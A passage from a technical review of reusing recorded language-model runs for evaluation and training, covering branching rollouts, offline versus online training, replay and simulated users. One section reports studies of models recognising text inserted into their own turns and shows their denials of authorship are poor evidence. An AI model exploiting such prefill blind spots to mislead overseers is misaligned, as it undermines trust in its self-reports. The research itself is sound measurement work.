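Quantisation made the effect of reuse much larger in some set-ups. For one Qwen2.5 model, 37% of runs changed with 16-bit weights and 83% with 4-bit weights. But when the experimenters converted the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit format, keeping their rounded values, the share fell to 33%. The increase therefore came mainly from the calculations the software uses for quantised weights. This could help explain why Gonuguntla's two models differed so much, although they also differed in size and quantisation method.

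A change in wording often doesn't change the outcome. On 500 school maths problems, reuse changed the text of 45% of a 4-bit model's answers but changed the correctness of only 12, with nine becoming correct and three becoming incorrect. Gonuguntla's edit distances are therefore not a substitute for measuring changes in success.

Outcomes can vary more on longer tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified. One agent's success rate ranged from 28.8% to 32.4% across ten repetitions of the whole benchmark with the same settings, at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0 never reduced the variation between repetitions and sometimes increased it.

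One swap and one control are not enough to judge a switch at a particular branch point, so the developer has to repeat both branches several times. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task from that point whichever model continues, a single swap and a single control will have different outcomes 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, of the time. Even without these repeats, averaging over many tasks can show whether switching helps in general.

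The same noise affects training methods that use branches. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) creates four branches for each software-repair run and uses the difference in reward to estimate how much an action contributed. For comparison, it tests a method that trains on the best branch whenever that branch beats the original run. The best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is, an effect known as the winner's curse. With the same number of branches and computing time, the results favoured using the differences, though they don't rule out that a better search method would do as well.

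### Recognising text that another model wrote

A control branch continues text that the same model wrote, while a swap branch continues another model's text. If models behave differently when continuing another model's text, that difference accounts for part of the measured effect of a swap. This is fine for evaluating a router, because a real switch also hands over another model's history, but it is a problem when a developer wants to know how the new model would have behaved if it had done the whole task itself, or when she replays production conversations to predict how an upgraded model will act.

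Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can recognise such text. They wrote 1,527 harmless questions about preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and asked each in seven phrasings. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it always made the same choice. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's side of the conversation, either in its reasoning, in the first 25 or so words of its answer, or as a complete earlier turn.

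Afterwards they asked the model whether it had written all the text attributed to it. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never denied writing text that was its own. With the most helpful instructions, it recognised 95% of the insertions into its reasoning. Warning models beforehand that text might have been inserted also made them more suspicious of text they had written themselves.

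The researchers separately recorded whether the model returned to its usual preference, which they call resistance. Opus 4.5 did so after 49% of the insertions into its reasoning. Across models, resistance and recognition were almost uncorrelated (0.08). When the insertion was an earlier turn, Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference without recognising the insertion in 28% of trials, and recognised it but went along with it in 4%. Style mismatches mainly affected recognition, while preference mismatches mainly affected resistance. A model may return to indie games because it likes them, regardless of who it thinks wrote the previous turn.

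Recognition was less consistent in realistic transcripts. Opus 4.5 was good at telling its own software-repair runs from those of other models but close to chance on chat logs, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Some models were more likely to identify a run as their own if it had succeeded. The evaluation software had added hidden tags to some messages, and removing them changed Opus 4.5's attribution rate on chat logs by 24 percentage points. Developers who build branches should therefore inspect the exact text that reaches the model, since the displayed transcript may omit such tags.

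### Changes in behaviour without a question

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues took 198 ordinary conversations, made versions in which one of the assistant's turns came from another source, and gave them to 14 models. When asked how likely a particular turn was to have been replaced, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave a replaced turn a higher rating than an original one about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also collected 38,808 replies after only asking the models to continue helping, and fewer than 1% of any model's replies mentioned tampering. The models were about as likely to carry on without question whether or not a turn had been replaced.

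That is reassuring for prefix replay, but the test only sorted replies into continuing, checking, correcting and refusing, so it could miss a change in writing style when a model continues with the task. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave an 85% probability that a formal, carefully structured turn came from elsewhere. When asked only to continue the same conversation, it copied that turn's style.

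*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) measures this kind of imitation. The experiment holds the user's fifth message fixed and changes only which model wrote the assistant's first four turns. A model that inherits another model's turns shifts towards that model. Most of the shift disappears within one or two turns, but some remains up to turn 12. In the models the experimenters ran locally, most of this remaining shift disappeared when the receiving model restated the inherited turns in its own words.

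Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models are about the next token, using entropy, H = −Σ p log p. Entropy is 0 if one token is certain and about 0.69 if two are equally likely. Five chat models each read all five models' answers to the same 20 prompts, and every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. Asvin G. and Lindsey report that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own output. In comparisons by size, the gap was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 for those with about 70 billion. A Llama model that hadn't yet been trained for chat showed no such gap.

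Even words that the model had written could raise its entropy if they didn't fit its plan. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, a chat model tends to settle on a food before it writes the first word. The researchers started its answer with "Haggis is", which the same model had written when asked to describe haggis. The rest of the answer had higher entropy than when the same opening followed the request about haggis, and this happened in all eight subject areas they tried. The model without chat training showed the reverse, so the vaguer request alone doesn't explain the result.

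Nobody had asked the model about authorship in these entropy tests, so they do show a spontaneous change. With random sampling, higher entropy makes the answers more varied. At temperature 0, it changes the answer only if a different token becomes the most probable.

The model used a different internal process to answer a direct question about authorship. When asked whether someone had supplied its opening words, Llama-3.1-70B compared the answer with what it had stored about the user's request. The researchers replaced the stored information about the vague request with information about the specific one, which matched the supplied opening. This lowered the probability of a "prefilled" verdict to below 1% in four of five subject areas, and it worked even when the replacement was made after the answer was complete. The part of the model's internal state that tracked surprise influences entropy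 but had no effect on the verdict. A developer therefore can't treat a model's "no" to this question as evidence that the supplied text didn't affect its behaviour. These experiments used simple prompts and models well behind the strongest available, and they didn't include agents, whose histories mix their own words with files and program output.

Whether an inherited history improves or worsens the final answer seems to depend on the pair of models. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested every ordered pair of nine models on 200 conversations per benchmark, with the second model taking over for the last turn. Switching from one model to another could hurt the answer while the reverse switch was harmless or even helpful, so no single correction would work for every pair. Switching between versions of GPT-5 made almost no difference on a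 conversational question-answering benchmark.

A developer can estimate the effect for her own pair of models by adding a third kind of branch, in which the new model restates the history in its own words and continues from that. For coding agents, *The Handoff Tax* (2026) compares handovers with restarts and with single-model runs, which helps show whether the inherited work is worth keeping. The developer with the 12,000 maths answers has less to worry about when she sends them back for checking, because the same model wrote them. That changes if the provider replaces the model, since the new one would be checking text it didn't write.

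## Experiments that train on fixed records and by interaction

Gonuguntla's branches show how quickly a record stops matching a new run, but not how much worse a policy becomes if it learns from such records. Researchers measure that by training one policy on a fixed record and another by interaction, then testing both. In most of these experiments, the language model is itself the policy, and it interacts with a user, a simulated user, or a program that checks its answers.

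The dialogue experiments are the most informative about a policy that acts on a separate language model, because their simulated user is also a language model. In the maths experiments, answers are marked against a key, so the same answer always gets the same mark. A stored mark therefore never goes out of date, and the record lacks only the answers that the policy has since learned to write. An adviser like the one Asawa and colleagues trained has an additional problem, because the responding model may answer the same advice differently on another call or after an update. The maths experiments show the effects of learning from the policy's old actions, but not from old responses.

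The results also matter mainly for policies that write free text. If a policy only chooses one of three instructions, a table of the outcomes for all three already covers every choice it can make, however much the policy changes.

### Dialogue with recorded and simulated users

Wang and colleagues, whose limit on simulation error was described earlier, also trained policies for two conversational tasks, maths tutoring and document editing. In the maths task, the policy tutors a student through a hard problem and gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct. In the editing task, the user gives vague instructions for improving a document, and the reward is the final document's BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences it shares with a reference version. Each conversation lasts up to seven rounds, and the policy receives its reward only at the end.

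The policy was a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained it in three ways:

- **Fixed histories:** the policy writes replies to recorded conversations.
- **Uncalibrated simulator:** the policy talks with a Qwen2.5 model that has only a prompt telling it to act as the user.
- **Calibrated simulator:** the policy talks with the same Qwen2.5 model after fine-tuning on recorded user turns, from 1,860 conversations for maths and 16,028 for editing.

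Each figure below is the average of three runs on 200 test cases, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Training | Maths, % correct | Editing, BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| Fixed histories | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 |
| Uncalibrated simulator | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 |
| Calibrated simulator | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 |

No people took part in the training or the final test. According to the researchers' appendix, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the turns used to fine-tune the calibrated simulator, though the researchers describe those turns as human. Qwen3-235B also played the user in the final test and judged the maths answers. The researchers call this test independent of the training simulator, even though they had fine-tuned the simulator to imitate Qwen3-235B. The scores therefore can't show that calibration would help with human users.

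The experiment is more informative about a policy that will eventually interact with a language model. In that case, Qwen3-235B corresponds to the responding model, and the calibrated simulator is a simulation fitted to it. In the editing task, the policy trained with the uncalibrated simulator ended 6 points below the untrained model and nearly 8 below the policy trained on fixed histories. Those histories came from conversations with Qwen3-235B, so in this task, training on records of the responding model worked better than training through live conversations with a simulator that had not been calibrated to it.

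Wang and colleagues blame the uncalibrated simulator's readiness to accept flawed work. That may be part of the reason, but the reward came from comparing the final document with the reference, so the policy couldn't raise its score just by getting the simulator to approve its work. A simulator that rarely objects could still harm training by giving the policy too little practice in responding to objections. The policy's output also grew from about 2,500 tokens to 4,000 with the uncalibrated simulator, but fell to 2,300 with the calibrated one.

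The other differences are less certain. In the maths task, interaction with the uncalibrated simulator beat fixed histories by 4.3 points, about two standard errors, and calibration added 2.2 points, about one standard error. In the editing task, interaction with the calibrated simulator beat fixed histories by 0.8 points, less than one standard error. These standard errors are rough because they come from only three runs.

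### Fresh conversations, turn by turn

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, compared recorded and fresh histories at each turn of a conversation. Their method, REFUEL, trains a policy on pairs of conversations with the same beginning:

1. The current policy talks with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. It writes a reply, and the conversation continues to the end.
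3. The program returns to the chosen turn, where the policy writes another reply and continues from there.
4. A reward model, trained to predict human ratings, scores both complete conversations.

The pairs are branching rollouts, used here to train a policy instead of to test a record. Since the current policy writes both continuations, the difference between the two scores is an unbiased estimate of how much better one reply is than the other. REFUEL then adjusts the policy π by least squares so that, as nearly as possible,

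(1/η) · [ln(π(y)/π_old(y)) − ln(π(y′)/π_old(y′))] = r − r′

where y and y′ are the two replies, r and r′ the scores of their conversations, and π_old the policy before the update. If y led to the better conversation, its probability rises relative to that of y′. The constant η controls the size of the change.

The policy was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-70B played the user in both training and testing, and GPT-4 compared the resulting conversations with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. Gao and colleagues also trained policies with a closely related method, REBEL, which uses the same kind of least-squares update. The table shows how often each policy won:

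| Earlier turns in training | Turns trained | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded | Last only | 60.0% | 51.6% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Fresh | Last only | 55.2% | 54.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Recorded | All | 58.3% | 53.8% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Fresh (REFUEL) | All | 55.2% | 58.8% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Fresh histories gave lower win rates at the first turn and higher ones at the third and fifth, whether the method trained only the last turn or all of them. Distribution shift would explain the later gains. No replies precede the first one, so fresh histories can't help there, but by the fifth turn the policy is responding to a conversation it has largely shaped. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the pattern across turns is better evidence than any single difference.

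With one learning rule, training all turns on recorded histories did as well on average as training only the last turn on fresh ones. With another, RLOO, it did better, averaging 50.2% against 48.0%. This contradicts the researchers' statement that methods with fresh histories consistently outperform those with recorded ones. But when both methods trained only the last turn, fresh histories raised the average by 2.0 to 3.7 points under all three rules the researchers tried.

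In another experiment, a list of questions from recorded conversations replaced the simulated user. The policy still wrote its own replies, but the next question was the same whatever it wrote. REFUEL again had the highest win rate, 79.6% on the same collection of prompts. People wrote the questions in one of the two datasets. If the policy asks a clarifying question, however, the list contains no answer, so the experiment can't show how the policy would deal with a user who responds to what it writes.

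### Explanations for the online advantage

Online training often has an advantage over offline training even when each exchange has only one answer, so there is no conversation history to go out of date. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using models much smaller than today's.

The experiment began with pairs of responses in which a model with 11 billion parameters, instead of human raters, had marked the better one. The offline policy learned directly from these pairs. The online policy learned from its own fresh responses, which were labelled throughout training by a smaller preference model trained on the same pairs. Both policies used the same loss, IPO, which raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one until the difference reaches a target.

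Both methods therefore started from the same information about what raters prefer, which gave online training no obvious advantage, but it reached higher peak performance on all four tasks. It also generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how far a policy's distribution of responses has moved.

Tang and colleagues tested five explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
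| --- | --- | --- |
| Online training covers a wider range of responses | Train offline on the online run's data, in shuffled order | Little improvement, except on one task |
| The recorded responses are too poor | Train offline on responses from the final online policy | Slightly better than the starting model |
| Offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad | Compare their accuracy with their win rates | Accuracy hardly related to win rate |
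| The loss depends on comparing two responses | Train only on the better response of each pair | Gap remained on two of three tasks |
| The models are too small | Train policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap narrowed slowly |

The experiments didn't completely rule out coverage as an explanation. When the policy learned only from the better response in each pair, training on the shuffled data worked about as well as the online run. Even with the original loss, larger policies came much closer to the online result on two of three tasks when they learned from the shuffled data. A developer would still need the online run, since it produced that data.

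Slight shuffling did no harm, but heavier shuffling eventually lowered performance sharply. Of the methods tested for improving an offline dataset, the best was to make sure that at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy. A record seems most useful while it contains the kind of responses the policy would write, so a developer may be able to renew it from time to time instead of at every update.

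### Refreshing the records periodically

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often they updated the copy of the policy that generated responses. They trained the policy, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, on the copy's responses for s updates, then copied the new weights over before generating more responses. Setting s = 1 makes training fully online, while an offline run generates responses only once, at the start. The main learning rule was *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which, like IPO, raises the probability of the better response in a pair relative to the worse one.

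For maths, a program compared each answer with a key. For chat, a reward model scored the responses. The results below are accuracy on the Math500 benchmark and the win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, which adjusts for length, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Generating copy updated | Maths | Chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Never (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9% | Too unstable |
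| Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Every 5 updates | – | 78.7% |
| Every update (online) | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Periodic refreshing gave nearly all the benefit of online training. In maths, the differences between the three refreshed settings were within about one standard error. Offline training produced about half of the online gain on both tasks, 6.3 of 11.3 points in maths and 26 of 56 in chat.

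The number of updates between refreshes is a poor measure of how outdated a record is, because large updates change a policy more than small ones. A more direct measure would be how much the probability of the stored responses has changed since the policy generated them. The instability on the chat data may have come partly from repetition. The data contained only 1,000 prompts, which the policy went through in 32 updates, so at 100 updates per refresh it would have trained on each stored response about three times. Settings that Lanchantin and colleagues had chosen for that task may also have contributed.

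For an adviser that acts on a commercial model, refreshing less often doesn't necessarily save money. If each update uses new responses, a run with s = 100 makes as many calls as an online run. It does save time, because the developer can send the calls for the next 100 updates all at once, but she has to reuse responses to reduce the number of calls.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) describes a variant that generates answers only four times in 4,096 updates. The variant stores each answer's probability when it is generated, so that later updates can account for how much the policy has changed since.

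### Offline training of a strong model

In *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026) improved a maths model without collecting new responses during training. They first fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters on 666,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1. This model then answered 6,068 hard questions eight times each, and another language model checked the answers against an answer key. The researchers discarded questions whose eight answers were all correct or all wrong, along with very long correct answers. That left 14,512 correct answers and 15,703 wrong ones.

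They trained the same model on these answers by minimising

L = −Σ Rᵢ · π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where Rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Here π(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so a long answer doesn't get a tiny value merely because it has more tokens. Training lasted 800 updates, or a little over three passes through the data.

Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and from 84.2% to 85.6% on AIME 2025. Each set has only 30 problems, so the gains amount to about one and a half problems in 2024 and less than half a problem in 2025. Answers also became 36% longer on the 2024 set and 53% longer on the 2025 set.

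Lu and colleagues argue that offline training is more stable and efficient than online methods such as GRPO. They can store one set of answers and reuse it to try different losses and learning rates, which saves computation. But they report no online run from the same starting model on the same questions, so the accuracy figures can't show which method is better. They also acknowledge that the best answers in a fixed dataset limit what offline training can achieve, and they recommend it mainly for models that are already strong.

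The result is compatible with that of Lanchantin and colleagues, who found an advantage for online training but whose offline policy also improved. In both cases the starting policy had generated the recorded answers, so the first updates used answers it was likely to give.

### Replaying an online run's own records

An online run produces records of a policy as it improves. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved every answer from such runs and tested whether a new copy of the starting model could learn from them. Most of the runs used small Qwen3 models and the learning rule MaxRL, which gives extra weight to problems the model rarely solves. The main run had 1,000 updates.

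The first replay repeated the original updates on the saved answers, in the same order and with the same rewards. In exact arithmetic this would reproduce the online run, but in practice accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose at first, then fell almost to zero by update 100. A replay with importance weights for each token followed the online run until about update 600, when its accuracy also dropped sharply.

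Small numerical differences may have started the divergence, and the learning rule can make it worse. Let π be the policy that wrote the answers, π̂ the policy in the replay, and p the share of π's answers to a problem that are correct. Apart from a weight for each problem, the average update is

E[(r − p) ∇ log π̂(y)], with answers y drawn from π

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ∇ log π̂(y) is the direction that makes answer y more probable. The part with r raises the probability of the recorded correct answers. The part with −p lowers the probability of all recorded answers, right or wrong. If π̂ and π are identical, the second part averages zero, because a policy can't make all of its own answers less probable at once. If they differ slightly, it pushes π̂ away from the answers that π tends to write, so the next batch fits π̂ even less well.

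Sheng and colleagues then tried *maximum likelihood replay*, which makes every recorded answer more probable and ignores the rewards. This pulls π̂ towards π, which corrects small differences between them. When they made one update per saved batch, in the original order, the new model followed the online run closely for all 1,000 updates. The average gap between the two on four benchmarks was 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points.

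The order of the batches made a large difference. With the batches in reverse order, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 57% to 70% within the first 100 updates, when the model was training on the online run's latest answers. It then fell back to 57% as the model reached the earliest answers. With shuffled batches, accuracy levelled off below that of the online run.

Training repeatedly on the last batch alone was often enough to nearly match the online model. On a set of logic puzzles, the starting model scored 71.9 points below the online model, averaged over different numbers of tries. Training on only the last of the 1,000 batches reduced the gap to 0.9 points. For a smaller model on school maths problems, the gap was 5.2 points after training on the last batch, 3.0 after the last five and 0.9 after the last 50.

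These results still depend on interaction, because an online learner had already found the better answers and the new model only had to copy them. Imitating the first batch teaches nothing on average, because the starting model wrote it. Similarly, a policy that imitates all of an ordinary log learns to act like the behaviour policy. The method is useful after an online run, for example to train another model. When Sheng and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on the records of a larger one, it did about as well on two benchmarks as when it was trained on fresh answers from the larger model's final version.

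A developer who had trained an adviser through live interaction with the responding model could save the adviser's advice and train a second adviser to imitate it, without calling the model again. If the provider had changed the model since then, the second adviser would copy advice that suited the earlier version.

### Why the results differ

No single experiment separately varies the horizon, the age of the records, their source and the learning rule, so explanations of the different results are partly inferred.

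The horizon matters because fresh histories can help only after the policy has influenced the conversation. The turn-by-turn results of Gao and colleagues fit this, but their conversations had at most five turns. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues tested whether the disadvantage of fixed records keeps growing over dozens of turns, as the theoretical limits allow. A long horizon can't explain the whole online advantage, since Lanchantin and colleagues found a large advantage even for single answers.

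Their experiments give the best evidence about how a record's age affects training, because they varied the refresh interval while keeping the starting model and the main learning rule the same. In maths, even records 100 updates old were recent enough to train on. But an interval that works when answers are checked against a key may be too long for training an adviser if the responding model changes between refreshes.

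The effect of the records' source is hard to separate from the effect of the learning rule. Tang and colleagues got little benefit from responses written by their final online policy, whereas Sheng and colleagues recovered most of an online run's improvement from its last batch. The learning rule may explain the difference. A loss that compares two responses can widen the gap between them without making the better one more probable, and in Tang and colleagues' experiments, offline training lowered the probability of the better responses in the dataset. Maximum likelihood replay raises the probability of every recorded answer, so it moves the policy directly towards the policy that produced them.

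The rule may also explain why replay in the original order reproduced the online run for Tang and colleagues but collapsed for Sheng and colleagues. IPO's loss pushes the difference between two responses back down once it exceeds a target, and the MaxRL replay had no such target.

The loss in *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* has a different safeguard. The gradient of π is π ∇ log π, so the push against a wrong answer weakens as its tokens become less probable. Importance weights have a similar effect, but in the MaxRL replay they only delayed the collapse. Lu and colleagues also used a low learning rate and stopped after 800 updates, so their success doesn't show that the loss would remain stable in a longer run. Testing that would require training the same model on the same stored answers with each rule, alongside an online run of equal length.

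## Comparisons of fitted simulations with the systems they imitate

A policy trained in a simulation can perform well even if the simulation was inaccurate, so to measure accuracy, researchers have to put the simulation and the real system in the same situations and compare the results. For a policy that acts on a language model, the most direct comparison is from Wang at Tencent, who simulated how a language model's token use and answer quality depend on the settings a controller chooses.

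### A simulated language model at Tencent

Wang compared simulated and real results on 630 records:

| | Simulated average | Real average | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer quality, from 0 to 1 | 0.856 | 0.887 | 0.028 |
| Tokens | 827 | 347 | 0.355 |

The average simulated quality was only 0.03 too low, but the correlation between simulated and real quality was almost zero, so a high simulated score was almost no evidence that the real answer would be good. With 630 records, the margin of error is about 0.08, so the true correlation is unlikely to be much above 0.1.

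The simulated token counts averaged more than twice the real ones, but they gave some indication of which calls would use more tokens. Wang fitted a correction that multiplies the simulated count by 0.3167 and adds 85.4, which lowers the average from 827 to 347. The correlation with the real counts stays at 0.355 because rescaling and shifting the simulated counts doesn't change it, so the corrected simulation still explains only about 13% of the variation in real token counts.

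A policy chooses by comparing options, so it needs accurate differences between them more than an accurate average. Suppose answers to a short prompt have a quality of 0.92 and answers to a long one 0.85, but the simulation gives 0.83 and 0.88. The simulated average is only 0.03 too low, but a policy trained on the simulation picks the long prompt and loses 0.07 in quality on every question.

The correlation of 0.028 may make the simulator look worse than it is. In Wang's later live test, the average quality of five quite different policies ranged only from 0.82 to 0.90. When real quality varies so little, random errors by the language model judging the answers can account for much of the variation in the scores, and no simulator can predict those errors. For example, if the standard deviation were 0.03 for real quality and 0.06 for the judge's errors, even a perfect prediction of real quality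 would have a correlation of only 0.45 with the scores. Generating and judging a second real answer for each record would show how predictable the scores are, but Wang doesn't report such a test.

Noise probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Wang's regressions explained 43% of the variation in quality on held-out data, which requires a correlation of at least 0.65 between predicted and actual quality. Quality was therefore fairly predictable when Wang deliberately varied the settings over a wide range. However, the data contained repeated trials of the same settings, so the held-out responses may not have tested the regressions on new settings. The regressions are also separate from the simulator in the 630-record comparison, so their accuracy isn't evidence that the simulator is accurate.

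Wang also changed one setting at a time in real calls. Allowing a lot of tool use cut token use by 68% and lowered quality by 0.25, because the model tried to use tools that weren't available. A simulation that assumed tool use increases both tokens and quality would get the direction of both effects wrong. Keeping more of the conversation history increased token use by only 3.9% in a single turn. Over five turns, however, keeping the full history took 9,586 tokens, while keeping little of it took 3,199, so a simulation fitted to single turns would badly underestimate how many tokens the history adds.

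### Repair and live test

Wang repaired the controllers by restricting their settings to ranges that had looked safe in real calls. Before the repair, about 80% of the main controller's choices had at least one setting beyond a danger threshold. Afterwards none could, because the ranges exclude those values.

A live test then ran five policies on 20 conversations of three turns each, which makes 300 turns in total and 60 per policy:

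| Policy | Tokens per turn | Judged quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Middle baseline | 934 | 0.888 |
| Conservative baseline | 704 | 0.899 |
| Main controller, repaired | 581 | 0.894 |
| Task-aware controller, repaired | 817 | 0.904 |
| Task-aware controller, not repaired | 264 | 0.824 |

The main controller used 17.4% fewer tokens than the conservative baseline (p = 0.022), and the test detected no difference in quality (p = 0.44). Wang acknowledges that this doesn't show the quality was equal. The 95% interval for the change in quality, calculated from the p-value, runs from a loss of about 0.018 to a gain of about 0.008, and it should be wider if turns in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. Wang hadn't decided beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable. The controller used 45% fewer tokens on complex reasoning, where quality fell from 0.90 to 0.88, but only 4% fewer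 on text writing.

The result supports the repaired controller more than the simulation that trained it. The live test didn't include the main controller without its repair, or a policy that picked random settings within the safe ranges. The savings could therefore come from the training, the safe ranges, or both.

### Simulated users

Researchers have made larger comparisons between simulated users and real people, though the size of the gap may be quite different when the imitated system is a language model. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark about airlines and online shops. The people and the simulators followed the same written instructions, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and dealt with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

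The researchers combined six scores into an index from 0 to 100. Four compare behaviour: style, how much information users give, how they seek clarification, and how they react to errors. The other two compare the agent's success rates and the ratings users give afterwards. Three separate groups of people did the tasks, and agreement between the groups scored 92.7 on the index. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

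Much of the gap between people and GPT-4o came from style. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number. The person typed just the name and postcode, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

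The agent also succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models simulating users than it did with people. Its success rate was 63.6% with people and as high as 77.8% with simulators. Four models trained specially to imitate users or human behaviour gave it a lower success rate than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty in following the role-play instructions, so the lower rates don't show that the models behaved realistically.

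When the researchers sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o differed from those with people by about 10 points on average. Its success rates with two groups of people differed by about 8. GPT-4o therefore came close to people on this measure, even though its style was unusual. A simulator with the wrong style may be good enough for a developer who only wants a success rate, but she can't tell from the transcripts whether it is.

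Asking a simulator to act more naturally didn't fix the problem. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. The share of its turns that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But the share that were uncertain rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the average error in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

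Even if the simulation had imitated users' messages perfectly, τ-bench's reward would still have differed from people's judgments of success. The reward is 1 if the shop's or airline's database ends up in the expected state, and 0 otherwise. Participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those with a reward of 1. Known errors in the benchmark may explain some of the disagreement. The participants were also playing a role, so they may have been more patient than customers with a real problem.

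Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, avoided role-play by starting from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with AI assistants. They took 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and used a language model to summarise what each user wanted. Each of 24 simulators then received these goals and talked with an assistant. The comparison worked as follows:

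1. A language model describes the user's behaviour in every conversation, including how the user makes requests, responds to answers and provides background.
2. A second model turns each description into a list of numbers.
3. A clustering program uses these lists to sort the real and simulated conversations into 500 groups of similar behaviour.
4. The researchers compare the share of real conversations in each group with the share of simulated ones, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the shares are identical.

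The lowest divergence for any simulator was 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing. The simulator that scored 0.411 was trained on WildChat, and its training data may have included some of the test conversations. The best of the others scored 0.466 on writing. Two sets of real users with similar goals had a divergence of only 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing, which is about what chance would produce with 5,000 conversations in 500 groups.

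On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced many more greetings and thanks than real users did. It also rarely imitated users who write tersely or give orders, so a policy trained with it would get little practice with such users. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation lowered the divergence on coding slightly, to 0.226.

Part of the measured gap may come from the set-up. The simulators talked with a Qwen3.5 model, while the real users had talked with other assistants. People write differently depending on how the assistant answers. The simulators also knew the goal from the start, whereas a real user may work it out during the conversation.

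The two studies rank simulators differently. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to simulate people, was nearly the best at imitating WildChat users on coding, with a divergence of 0.247. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, it scored far below the leaders, with an index of 46.9. Talking about code with only a general goal requires less attention to instructions than playing a customer with a specified order and budget. A developer therefore can't assume that a simulator validated on one task will be accurate on another.

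Mehri and colleagues also compared the simulators with one another. In 30% of these comparisons the divergence was below 0.10, far closer than any simulator came to real users. This suggests that language models may be easier than people for another language model to imitate, which is encouraging for developers who want to simulate a responding model. But the similarity was in how the models act as users, and two models that thank the assistant equally often may still differ in which maths problems they solve.

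### Simulated environments

Other simulations imitate the software that an agent works in. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to imitate two text games, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (laboratory experiments). The agent types a command, and the language model predicts the game's reply.

In the simplest version, the model gets only a description of the game and the history so far. The researchers' method, Trace2Env, first turns recordings of successful runs, 40 for ALFWorld and 30 for ScienceWorld, into a reference that lists the available commands, examples of real replies, and rules inferred from them. During a simulated run, the model consults this reference and keeps a separate record of the current state, such as which objects the agent is carrying.

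The researchers then took the commands from every simulated run, whether or not it had succeeded, and entered them in the real game:

| Game and simulation | Success in the real game | Success in the simulation | Success of the simulated run's commands in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld, prompt only | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| ScienceWorld, prompt only | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
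| ScienceWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

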